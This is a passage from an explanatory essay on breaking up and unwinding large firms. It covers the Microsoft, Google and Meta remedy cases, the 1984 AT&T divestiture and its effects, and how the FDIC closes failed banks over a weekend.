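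Electricity kept flowing because the Act removed the owners above the local utilities and left the utilities alone, with the same crews running the same power stations. The SEC also avoided the hardest part of an antitrust case, proving that a particular group had broken the law, because Congress had already decided that the holding groups should be broken up. One Supreme Court ruling settled the constitutional question for all of them. Distributing shares did less harm than in the Standard Oil case because Congress wanted companies that state regulators could control, and did not expect neighbouring utilities to compete.

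But the work took more than twenty years, even though Congress passed the Act six years after the stock market crash, when the industry was deeply unpopular.

### Microsoft, 2000 to 2004

Since then, the American government has asked courts to break up several technology companies. It won an order against Microsoft but later lost it. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered the company to split into one business selling the Windows operating system and another selling applications such as Word. The government argued that an independent applications company would want its programs to run on rival operating systems, which would help those systems compete with Windows.

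The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, vacated the order in June 2001. It agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but Jackson had held no evidentiary hearing on the breakup and had not adequately explained it. The court also removed him for giving private interviews to reporters during the case.

The ruling also set a test that still governs these cases in Washington. To justify a breakup, the government needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the firm's power than it needs to show that the firm broke the law. The judges added that courts had usually broken up companies that grew by merger, whereas Microsoft had mostly grown on its own.

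Under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped its request to break up Microsoft in September 2001 and then settled. Microsoft agreed to disclose the technical interfaces that rival programs needed to work with Windows. The D.C. Circuit approved the settlement in 2004, and court supervision ended in 2011.

The Disruptive Competition Project argues that there turned out to be no need to break up Microsoft, since phones and tablets ended its dominance of computing anyway. That may be right, but Microsoft faced years of litigation and supervision while those rivals were growing, and nobody knows how it would have treated them otherwise.

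### Google keeps Chrome

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. It had paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies billions of dollars to make it the default search engine on terms that shut out its rivals. The government asked him to make Google sell its web browser, Chrome, which sends users to Google by default and accounts for about 20% of American searches. Mehta refused in September 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

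Causation was the main legal obstacle to a forced sale. Google argued that the government had to prove Google would have lost its dominance without the illegal contracts. Mehta rejected this, because nobody can reconstruct how the market would have developed without them. But he still could not attribute Google's dominance to the illegal conduct closely enough to justify a sale, because Google also had the best search engine, a record of innovation and a strong brand.

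He also thought that forcing Google to sell Chrome did not fit the offence. The illegal contracts were with other companies, and Google had built Chrome itself. The case covered only the US market, but more than 80% of Chrome's monthly users live elsewhere. The government's own economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would move 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

Mehta called a sale of Chrome "incredibly messy and highly risky" because the browser depends on Google for sign-in, data storage, security, automatic updates and translation, as well as for finance and human resources. A Google witness said that re-creating this infrastructure would be hard, if not impossible.

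Instead, Mehta barred exclusive contracts for search, Chrome and Google's AI products, and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Google must also supply those competitors with search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. A technical committee will help enforce the judgment, which lasts six years. Google had asked for three, and the government for up to ten. Google may still pay companies such as Apple for default placement, because Mehta feared a ban would badly hurt them.

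One of Mehta's reasons for refusing to order a sale in the Google case is hard for any government to overcome. He held that the plaintiffs had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale, but the best evidence that a conduct remedy has failed comes from trying it for years. The precedent is United Shoe Machinery, which dominated the market for shoemaking machines. Ten years after the original 1953 judgment, competition had still not been restored. In 1968 the Supreme Court told the trial judge to consider stronger measures, and the company had to sell assets. The plaintiffs in the Google case similarly proposed that Google should have to sell Android, its phone operating system, only if other measures failed, but Mehta refused that too.

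The case also shows how much a market can change during litigation. No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta wrote that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search, but he designed several of the orders to stop Google from extending its dominance to chatbots.

Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that federal enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to reverse the decision on payments to Apple and others, and that state officials told the court Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults". The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early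 as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Google keeps its advertising exchange

Google also runs much of the system that places ads on other companies' websites. Publishers use its DFP software to offer ad space, and its AdX exchange auctions that space while the page loads. Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two products and monopolised both markets. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to order Google to sell AdX and eventually DFP.

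On 2 September 2026 Brinkema declined to order a breakup of Google's ad tech business, and her full opinion became public two weeks later. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". Montoya (2026), who criticizes the ruling, sets out the judge's reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and that conduct remedies would achieve the same result. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in tying cases, and she faulted the government for not having a committed buyer.

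Google and the government disagreed about whether Google's ad business had parts that could be separated. Google bought DoubleClick, the company behind AdX and DFP, in 2008, and later merged the two products into one called Ad Manager. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported Google's claim that AdX and DFP no longer existed as things that could be sold. But the government put on record an internal study, Project Sunday, in which Google had considered different ways of selling that business.

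Potential buyers testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining the business, as in any acquisition. If judges require a signed buyer before ordering a sale, they will order few sales. Standard Oil and the power companies avoided this problem by distributing shares in the new companies to their existing shareholders. That might not have worked for AdX, which would still have needed Google's systems for some time after becoming independent.

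Brinkema also worried about delay. She remarked during the trial that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months and push any sale well into 2028. Conduct remedies could start sooner. Brinkema acknowledged in her opinion that AI had changed advertising technology less than it had changed search, but wrote that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" might overtake a long breakup.

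Google must now let rival exchanges work with DFP as AdX does, share auction data with them in real time, and stop its ad-buying tool from favouring its own products. A monitor will check compliance for six years, though the government wanted fifteen. According to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), the Justice Department had warned that Google could still manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". Montoya adds that Google had replaced one objectionable policy with another when customers complained, and that Brinkema rejected nearly all the proposed rules against retaliation. Google's lawyers had a good answer to some of this, because the government's lead economist conceded, when Brinkema questioned him, that well-made and enforced conduct remedies would make a sale unnecessary. The monitor will have to find out whether these remedies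 are well made.

Unlike the US court, the European Commission concluded that only a partial sale would fix the same conduct (Constantin 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). By October 2026, Google was appealing in the American case, and the Justice Department had not ruled out appealing the refusal to order a sale.

### Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Usman noted that both businesses could survive as independent companies, which would make them much easier to separate than something Facebook had built itself.

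The FTC's case against Meta never reached a remedy. Judge James Boasberg dismissed it after a trial in November 2025, ruling that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the case and had not done so. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. According to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta says on appeal that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's news feed and 5% on Instagram. This is a serious problem for the FTC, which had defined the market as one for keeping up with friends and family, although Meta itself decides how much of the feed to give to strangers' videos. In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the D.C. Circuit to revive the suit.

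Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts the two Google rulings and the Meta ruling as three defeats in three attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

### Do breakups work?

The economist Robert Crandall surveyed the best-known cases in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001). He found "very little evidence that such relief is successful in increasing competition", raising output or lowering prices. His one exception was the 1984 breakup of AT&T, and he thought a simple regulation could have achieved the same result.

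His finding is a fair warning, but it rests on very few cases. The Disruptive Competition Project counts only three breakups in cases that did not involve mergers, and even on a longer list, the cases are decades apart and differ in almost every way. It is also hard to know what prices would have been without the breakups. Standard Oil's successors grew as car use spread, which changed the oil industry more than any court ruling did. Several of the failures had an obvious cause. A breakup that leaves the same shareholders owning 34 companies in different territories is a weak test of competition between separately owned rivals. The sample omits the power companies, because Congress dismantled them under a different law.

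In *Unscrambling the Eggs* (2021), the economists John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti reply to the practical objections to breakups. Kwoka has advised the FTC, and Valletti the European Commission. They argue that courts overstate the difficulty, because companies sell and spin off units all the time. Hewlett-Packard, for example, split itself in two in about a year, with some 300,000 employees.

Hewlett-Packard's split shows that separating a large technology company is technically possible, but it is weaker evidence about doing so against the company's will. Hewlett-Packard chose where to cut and wanted both halves to succeed. A firm under a court order has reason to hand over a weakened business, and only its own engineers know how the parts fit together. Buyers can also fail. In 2015 the grocery chain Haggen bought 146 stores that Albertsons and Safeway had to sell to merge, and it filed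 for bankruptcy within months. Kwoka and Valletti's argument is strongest where a unit has recently run on its own or where the company has already planned a sale, as Google had with Project Sunday.

Much of the public argument comes from groups with paying supporters. The Disruptive Competition Project belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. The US Chamber of Commerce, which businesses fund, filed a brief supporting Meta. On the other side, the Open Markets Institute filed briefs for the government in both Google cases, as its employee Vaheesan (2026) discloses in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. Charitable foundations pay for much of the institute's work. Its staff worked at New America, a think tank that took money from Google, until New America pushed them out in 2017 after they praised a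 European fine against Google.

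## Dividing a working network: the AT&T breakup

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) split itself up while the whole country was using its network. In 1983 its Bell System had $149.5 billion in assets, almost a million employees and 87 million telephone lines, according to *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (Gilroy, 1984), a Congressional Research Service report. On 1 January 1984 the system became eight separate companies.

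Before the breakup, 22 local companies connected homes and offices to the nearest exchange, a division called Long Lines carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. In the early 1970s the Bell System had more than 85% of both local and long-distance service and 82% of the equipment market, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). No rival could afford to run a second wire to every house, so anyone selling long-distance calls or telephones had to connect to a local company, and AT&T owned most of those.

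### The 1956 settlement and the second lawsuit

The Justice Department first tried to divide AT&T in 1949, when it sued to make the company give up Western Electric. It settled in 1956 and let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T agreed to stay out of every business except regulated communications and to license its patents, the existing ones free of charge. AT&T's managers did not think they were giving up much by staying out of computers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, had told the department that it saw no need to separate Western Electric, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

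The patent licences helped inventors outside telecommunications, where follow-on innovation rose, according to AcaWiki's *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, a summary of a later study. But the settlement left AT&T in control of the local lines and drew so much criticism that a House subcommittee held hearings on it.

The FCC then began to let competitors in. In 1968 it allowed customers to attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's network, and in 1969 it allowed a small company, MCI, to sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago. AT&T responded by requiring a protective device between its network and any telephone it had not made. It charged a monthly fee for the device, and manufacturers complained that AT&T was slow to deliver it. Long-distance rivals complained that AT&T's local companies gave them worse connections than they gave Long Lines.

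The FCC was not much help. It said in the early 1970s that it could not effectively regulate Western Electric's prices, and it tried to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service until a federal appeals court overruled it in 1977. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, arguing that the 1956 restrictions had not worked. This time it wanted to separate the local companies, as well as Western Electric, from AT&T.

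The trial began in Washington in January 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. Several members of President Reagan's cabinet wanted to drop the case, and the Defense Department argued that a breakup would endanger military communications. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". He thought AT&T would always be tempted to use its steady profits from regulated local service to undercut rivals in unregulated businesses.

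In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, writing that the government's evidence showed many violations over a long period. AT&T's managers now thought they would probably lose, and they most feared losing Western Electric. They preferred to give up the local companies, which were less profitable, in return for freedom from the 1956 limits. The two sides settled on those terms on 8 January 1982.

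### From settlement to separation

Greene could not rewrite the settlement, but the law required him to decide whether it served the public interest, so he could refuse to approve it. He received over six hundred comments, as his opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* records. In August 1982 he demanded ten changes, and both sides accepted them. The work then went in this order:

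- 24 August 1982: Greene approved the decree. AT&T had six months to submit a plan and another year to carry it out.
- 16 December 1982: AT&T filed its plan, which grouped the 22 local companies under seven regional ones.
- 20 April 1983: Greene approved a map that divided the Bell territory into 161 local areas.
- 5 August 1983: Greene approved the plan, after AT&T and the government had agreed to six more changes.
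- 21 November 1983: investors began provisional trading in the shares of all eight companies.
- 1 January 1984: the companies separated.

Greene had insisted on approving the plan himself because, as he explained in April 1983, he could not tell whether the settlement would benefit the public until he had seen how AT&T meant to carry it out.

### Where the line went

Baxter's department wanted to separate the regulated monopolies from the competitive businesses. Local service seemed to be a natural monopoly, meaning one company could supply it more cheaply than several could, but long distance did not, because MCI was already carrying calls between cities.

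Drawing this principle on a map was harder, because people call nearby towns as well as other states. The decree, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), defined a local area as one or more neighbouring exchange areas with common social and economic ties. An area could not cross a state border or include substantial parts of two metropolitan areas without Greene's permission. The local companies carried calls within each area, including some billed as toll calls, while AT&T and its rivals carried calls between areas.

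The breakup divided the physical network at AT&T's long-distance switches. The local companies owned the exchanges and the trunk lines up to those switches, while AT&T kept the switches and the network beyond them.

### Assets, staff and debts

The regional telephone companies received about 77% of the assets and 60 to 70% of the staff. Each started with between $15 billion and $21 billion in assets and between 74,700 and 99,100 employees. AT&T kept $34.3 billion in assets and about 373,000 employees. Shareholders kept their AT&T shares and received one share in each regional company for every ten they held, so nobody had to find buyers for the new companies.

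Some buildings and machines served both AT&T and the local companies. The decree prohibited joint ownership, and Greene added a rule that a shared asset went to the local company if that company used it more than AT&T did. The other side could lease capacity on it.

AT&T could have weakened the departing companies by loading them with debt. Greene therefore required them to start with debt ratios of about 45%, on terms typical of AT&T's own borrowing. He allowed 50% for Pacific Telephone, which was in worse financial condition. AT&T also divided the pension fund, and for one year, employees could move between the companies without losing service credits.

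Most of Greene's other changes helped the local companies, because he did not want the breakup to raise local rates. He gave them the profitable Yellow Pages directories, the right to sell but not make telephones, the Bell name, and free use of AT&T's existing patents and any issued in the next five years.

Bell Labs stayed with AT&T. The seven regional companies set up a smaller research organisation, Bell Communications Research, which they owned in equal shares. Its 1984 budget was $878 million, and it expected to employ about 8,000 people by the end of that year. It was also the single point of contact for national security and emergencies, which met part of the Defense Department's objection. Until September 1987, AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Labs had to give the local companies priority for any research, equipment or support they needed to comply with the decree.

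### Equal access for rivals

Before the split, MCI's customers had to dial an access code to make a long-distance call, while AT&T's customers dialled only the number. The decree required the local companies to give every carrier access equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's, and to let each customer choose a carrier and reach it without a code.

Each local company had to begin offering equal access by 1 September 1984, extend it to a third of its lines a year later, and provide it by 1 September 1986 at every exchange where a carrier asked for it. The company could ask for an exemption where an exchange was small or had old electromechanical switches, if the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. Until a carrier got equal access, it paid a reduced charge. Greene did not insist on identical technical quality, because that would have meant rebuilding much of the local network for no real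 benefit.

AT&T also had an advantage in location. For the first seven years, a local company had to charge a rival within five miles of an AT&T switch as though the rival were at the switch. Without this rule, AT&T might have paid less than its rivals because the Bell System had already put its switches in convenient spots.

Gilroy puts the cost of new equipment for equal access at about $2.5 billion. The local companies were to recover it by charging the carriers, and AT&T had to pay whatever they had not recovered by the start of 1994. The other large known cost is a $5.5 billion charge AT&T took against its 1983 earnings, mostly to write down the assets it was keeping. This cut the year's profit to $248.7 million.

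### One judge for twelve years

Greene kept the power to interpret, enforce and change the decree, and he could act without being asked. Disputes reached him almost at once, and in March 1984 he was dealing with AT&T's demand that Pacific Bell connect its coinless public telephones, in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc* (1984). The regional companies also applied for permission to enter new businesses. He could grant it if there was no substantial possibility that they would use their local monopolies to impede competition in those businesses.

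In May 1990, nearly four years after the last equal-access deadline, Greene wrote in *U.S. v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1990) that a number of equal-access issues were still unresolved. A U.S. Department of Justice brief refers to numerous appeals from his orders. The AT&T breakup needed a great deal of supervision, even though breakups are supposed to need less than conduct orders. This was largely because the decree also set rules for how the local companies treated every carrier and barred them from certain businesses.

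### What customers noticed

Customers who had dealt with one telephone company now dealt with at least two. If the local company collected AT&T's long-distance charges, the decree required it to print "There is no connection between this company and AT&T" on the bill. AT&T took over rented telephones, which customers could keep renting or buy. When a telephone went dead, the customer had to work out whether the fault was in the local company's line or in AT&T's handset.

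Local bills rose. AT&T had long used its profits from long-distance, business and city customers to keep rates low for homes and rural areas, and competition made this unsustainable. The FCC also planned a monthly charge on every line, starting with larger businesses in June 1984 and reaching households by June 1985. The Federal Judicial Center reports that in the years after the breakup consumers paid more and were less satisfied with service quality.

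*Monopoly Unveiled* (2024), a paper on telephone breakups in the United States and Mexico, finds that telephones and long-distance calls became cheaper. The breakup was only part of the reason. The FCC had opened the market for telephones years earlier, and some of the fall in long-distance prices came from moving part of the local network's cost out of call prices and into a monthly charge. That change probably left people who made few long-distance calls worse off.

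### Why the split was feasible

AT&T consented to the breakup, so the people who understood the network planned how to divide it. The courts in the Google cases could not count on that cooperation. But AT&T agreed only after seven years of litigation and a ruling that suggested it would lose, and it chose what to give up. Most newspapers reported the settlement as a victory for the company.

The network was also easier to divide because the 22 local companies already had their own names and territories, which they kept under the plan. AT&T had plenty of managers too, as the 2001 paper *United States v. Microsoft* points out in arguing that the success of its breakup was a poor guide to breaking up a software company.

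The FCC had already done much of the technical work. It had set the standard plug for connecting a telephone by 1975, defined where communications ended and data processing began, and started to design the charges that carriers would pay for local access. Kramer (2022), in *A Lesson from the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, argues that the court could simply adopt this framework, and that neither the FCC nor the Justice Department would have succeeded alone. Kramer wrote for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that wants a similar regulator for internet companies, but the FCC's rules and the decree clearly overlap.

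The same judge heard the trial, changed the settlement, approved the map and ruled on the disputes, so the companies did not have to explain the network to someone new each time. The disadvantage was that one unelected judge decided for twelve years which businesses some of the country's largest companies could enter.

### What happened to innovation

Bell Labs invented the transistor and the solar cell, and many people feared that the breakup would ruin it. Watzinger and Schnitzer used patents to test this. They compared 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had obtained at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 neighbouring fields where it had obtained fewer. Patenting in the two groups moved together through the 1970s and began to diverge in 1983.

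Between 1982 and 1990, patents by American inventors rose 19% more in Bell's fields than in the comparison fields (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. Firms with no earlier patents accounted for 37% of the increase.

To judge Bell's own performance, the economists compared it with a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that matched its record before the breakup. The Bell companies filed 107 fewer patents a year than this combination, a drop of about 24%. But by a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more of the kind that later inventors cited most. Schnitzer and Watzinger suggest in a later summary that a monopolist has little reason to replace its own products. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because it feared people would make fewer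 calls.

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and a federal appeals court for patents, set up in 1982, may have encouraged companies to file more of them. The economists checked for this by looking at research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, which rose from about 4% of sales to about 6%. When they left out software and data-processing patents, the number of patents still rose by 16%. They also found a rise of about 15% in oil-related patents after the Standard Oil breakup, though the records for that period are poorer.

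The gap between telecommunications and the comparison fields would overstate the gain to the country if inventors moved from those fields into telecommunications. The study also cannot separate the effect of the breakup from that of the decree's other provisions, including equal access and AT&T's freedom to sell computers. American firms did not collect all the benefit either. The United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988.

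### Would equal access alone have been enough?

Crandall counted AT&T as the one successful breakup in his survey, but in 2003 he and the economist Clifford Winston argued that it had not been necessary. Stapp (2020) quotes their case at length in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*. They attribute the lower long-distance prices to the equal-access rule, which the FCC could have imposed without an antitrust case. Canada's regulator imposed such a rule in 1993 and left Bell Canada whole, and competition developed much faster there than in the United States. Stapp adds that prices fell by similar amounts in Canada and the European Union.

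The Canadian case is good evidence that a determined regulator can open a long-distance market without a breakup. But Canada acted nine years after the AT&T breakup, when carriers in other countries had already shown what equal access required. It is also less clear that the FCC was a determined regulator. Crandall and Winston themselves say that it was trying to keep MCI out in 1974. They conclude that the lawsuit overcame a bad regulator, which is an argument for better regulation but does not show that the government had an easier remedy at the time.

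The FCC had changed its mind by 1982 and was working towards equal access, so it would probably have issued a rule anyway, but the local companies may not have obeyed it. Kramer notes that they kept giving rivals inferior connections even after the FCC required them to connect. As long as AT&T owned them, they had a reason to find problems with $2.5 billion of work that would mainly help its competitors. After the split, they collected access charges from every carrier and could not sell long-distance service between areas themselves, so they gained nothing by favouring one carrier.

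The argument is weakest on equipment, because equal access for long-distance carriers does not affect whose switches a local company buys. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. A purchasing rule might have had the same effect, but regulators had been trying to restrain AT&T's conduct for decades.

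The timing of the patents does not show whether equal access or separation deserves more credit. Patents began to rise in 1983, before any exchange had to offer equal access, but inventors had known since January 1982 that it was coming. Equal access probably did most to bring down long-distance prices, and separation did more for equipment makers.

### The 1996 Act and the mergers

President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996. It let local telephone companies, long-distance carriers and cable companies compete with one another. The regional companies could sell long-distance service in their own territories once the FCC found that they had opened their local networks to rivals. In April Greene ended the decree, effective from the day of the signing.

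The companies then began to combine. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX, the regional company for New York and New England, then bought the telephone company GTE and became Verizon in 2000. It later bought MCI. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis and Ameritech, and in 2005 bought its former parent, AT&T, for $16 billion. It took the AT&T name and, the following year, bought BellSouth. US West is now part of Lumen, so three companies hold what remains of the seven.

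Stapp takes the mergers as a sign that the breakup went against the economics of the industry, since a national network is cheaper to run and more useful to its customers. He also asks how dividing one national monopoly into seven regional ones could have given anyone more choice. The regional division mostly did not, but that was not its purpose. The important change was separating the local lines from the businesses that depended on them. The decree left the number of regional companies open, and AT&T proposed seven.

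The mergers partly reversed that cut, because SBC and Verizon ended up owning both local lines and long-distance networks. By then the local line was a much weaker bottleneck, partly because mobile phones had spread. The United States had more than 109 million of them in 2000, while the consulting firm McKinsey had told AT&T in 1980 to expect 900,000. Equipment manufacturing stayed separate, since AT&T had spun it off in 1996, along with most of Bell Labs, as a new company called Lucent.

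A better objection is that the government let the local telephone companies merge before households had much choice of local service. That criticism applies to the merger reviews and the 1996 Act, since the decree did not provide for competition in local calls. If the aim in 1982 was to keep the telephone industry divided into small companies, the breakup failed within about twenty years. It was more successful in giving MCI and the equipment makers time to establish themselves, though Verizon eventually bought MCI.

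## Closing a bank without stopping payments

American regulators close an ordinary bank over a weekend, whereas AT&T had sixteen months between the approval of its breakup decree and the separation of its companies. Most of the bank's customers can use their cards and write cheques throughout the weekend. Because payments are critical, regulators try to have another bank ready to take them over before announcing the closure.

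Closing a bank also means revoking its charter, which states now rarely do to other companies. The authority that granted the charter revokes it and appoints a receiver, normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that insures deposits. The FDIC then carries out the resolution, the legal process for taking over a failing bank and closing, selling or restructuring it outside ordinary bankruptcy.

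### Why bankruptcy suits banks badly

When an ordinary American company cannot pay its debts, it usually files for bankruptcy. Creditors must stop collecting while a court oversees a sale of the assets or a reorganisation, which can take years. A furniture maker can survive the wait because it can keep making and selling furniture in the meantime.

Money in a current account is a loan to the bank that the customer can call in at any moment, and people use that right to pay rent and wages. Because these customers are creditors, an order that makes every creditor wait also stops those payments.

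Fear of such a freeze can make a bank fail. A bank keeps only a small part of its deposits in cash and lends out most of the rest for years. The first customers to withdraw get all their money, and the last have to wait for the court, so withdrawing at the first rumour is sensible even for someone who thinks the bank is probably sound. If enough people do it, the bank has to sell its loans quickly at low prices, which can make a solvent bank insolvent.

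In the half-century before the FDIC existed, unwinding a failed bank in the United States took about six years, according to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), and depositors got back only part of their money. The bank stopped all operations at once, and local businesses lost a lender that knew their reputation and their market, things a distant bank could not easily learn. About 9,000 banks failed in the four years before Congress created the FDIC in 1933, and CBS News puts depositors' losses between 1929 and 1933 at about $1.3 billion.

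Deposit insurance took away most people's reason to join a bank run. It began in January 1934 with a limit of $2,500 and now covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account ownership. No depositor has lost insured money since. Banks still fail regularly. Zhang counts 3,520 failures since 1933, with only five years (2005, 2006, 2018, 2021 and 2022) without one. Insurance accounts for only part of the improvement, because many of the weakest banks had already closed by 1933.

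### The weeks before the closure

Regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days of its tangible equity falling to 2% of its assets. Tangible equity is roughly what shareholders would have left after the bank paid its debts, ignoring assets such as goodwill. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes how the agency uses the 90 days. Its staff collect records of the bank's deposits, loans, contracts and computer systems, and outside specialists value a sample of the loans. The FDIC then invites healthy banks to sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the records in a secure online data room and submit sealed bids, ideally one or two weeks before the closure. The failing bank stays open throughout, and if it finds new capital, the FDIC calls off the sale.

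The law requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. One option is to pay out the insured deposits and sell the assets itself. Suppose a failed bank has deposits of 100, of which the FDIC insures 80, and assets worth 90. If a buyer takes only the insured deposits, the FDIC and the uninsured depositors share the loss of 10 in proportion to their claims, so the FDIC loses 8 and the uninsured depositors lose 2. A bidder who wants all the deposits must therefore offer at least 2 more than a rival who wants only the insured ones.

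The FDIC usually sells a failed bank's business to another bank. By Zhang's figures, it has resolved 71% of failures this way and 27% by paying out the insured deposits. To attract bidders, it sometimes agrees to cover part of the future losses on doubtful loans.

### From Friday evening to Monday morning

In January 2009 regulators closed the Bank of Clark County in Vancouver, Washington, which had 100 employees and $446 million in assets. WVIA's *Anatomy Of A Bank Takeover* (2009), an almost minute-by-minute account of the closure, describes how about 80 FDIC agents checked into a hotel under false names because news of their arrival could have started a run.

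- Thursday, 9 p.m.: the FDIC phoned Umpqua Bank, a nearby competitor, to say that it would be taking over the Bank of Clark County and must tell nobody.
- Friday, noon: an Umpqua vice-president attended a briefing at a hotel two miles from the failing bank's main office.
- 5:01 p.m.: two FDIC agents and a state regulator told the chief executive that his bank had failed. By 5:04 the FDIC's manager on site had the news by BlackBerry.
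- 6 p.m.: the chief executive told his staff in the lobby, and the 80 agents came in shortly afterwards.
- 6:20 p.m.: the agents spread out through the building. They changed the website, checked the safe deposit boxes and counted the cash by hand, which took three hours.
- 6:25 p.m.: three agents gave the head of information systems a drive with instructions for the bank's computers. They needed to shut the systems down for perhaps an hour, so that nobody could move money online while they sorted the accounts.
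- Saturday to Monday: the agents, about 50 of the bank's own staff and 100 Umpqua employees worked round the clock. They rebuilt the balance sheet and checked every account against the insurance limit.
- Tuesday morning: the branches were due to reopen. Monday was a public holiday, which gave the team an extra day.

The bank's own staff did much of the work as temporary employees of the FDIC. When regulators closed Heritage Community Bank near Chicago the next month, CBS News' *Your Bank Has Failed* (2009) recorded an FDIC official telling its employees that their old pay had stopped at 6 p.m. and their FDIC pay had begun at 6:01. Employees had less protection than depositors, and Umpqua needed only about a third of the Clark County staff.

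A receiver can work this fast because Congress gave it powers that a bankruptcy trustee lacks. The FDIC can transfer a bank's assets and debts to a buyer without anyone's consent, and courts cannot issue an injunction to stop it. Landlords and software suppliers cannot end their contracts just because the bank has failed, since clauses that allow this are unenforceable against the receiver. The FDIC can cancel burdensome contracts, usually within 180 days, and owes only direct damages. Creditors have at least 90 days to file claims and can go to court if the FDIC rejects them. The drawback of these powers is that people who think the regulators made a mistake can mostly only seek money afterwards.

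Regulators still use the same routine. On the evening of Friday 27 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana. It was the seventh American bank to fail that year and the largest since 2024, according to Duster (2026) in *Federal regulators close Indiana's United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure*. First Citizens Bank took over its 22 branches. In an announcement reprinted by The Highland County Press as *Indiana based United Fidelity Bank assets assumed by First-Citizens Bank*, the FDIC told customers that their cheques and cards would work all weekend, that branches would reopen on Saturday or Monday, and that they could phone the agency on Sunday afternoon.

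That continuity was expensive. According to Associated Press' *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024* (2026), the FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $1.83 billion, nearly a third of the bank's $5.9 billion in assets. Banks pay for the fund through premiums. Percival's *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years* (2026) reports that First Citizens got the assets at a discount of $2.6 billion. The deal left out certain brokered deposits, which banks collect through intermediaries.

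### When no buyer is ready

A bank that runs out of cash can fail within days, leaving little or no time for an auction. The FDIC can then pay insured depositors directly, generally on the next business day. This protects their savings, but it closes the accounts that their wages go into and their bills come out of. To give people time to move their accounts, the FDIC can set up a temporary national bank that does little except hold the insured deposits. Most of these banks have lasted 30 to 45 days.

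For a bank worth selling whole, the FDIC can instead create a bridge bank. The Comptroller's office charters a new national bank, and the FDIC moves the deposits and chosen assets into it, replacing the old directors and any executives who contributed to the failure. Customers keep their accounts while the FDIC looks for a buyer, which it has two years to find, with up to three one-year extensions. In March 2023, the FDIC used bridge banks for two large banks after sudden withdrawals left no chance to market them before they failed, as it explained in the Federal Register.

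Even an experienced agency can mistime a closure. In July 2008 the FDIC took over IndyMac, a California lender, and shut its branches before the end of the West Coast working day. Newspapers printed photographs of customers banging on the doors, according to NASCUS's *Veteran of FDIC Takeover Tells What It’s Like* (2023). FDIC staff spent that weekend separating insured from uninsured deposits before crowds arrived on Monday. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, later put the cost at more than $9 billion for a $33 billion bank.

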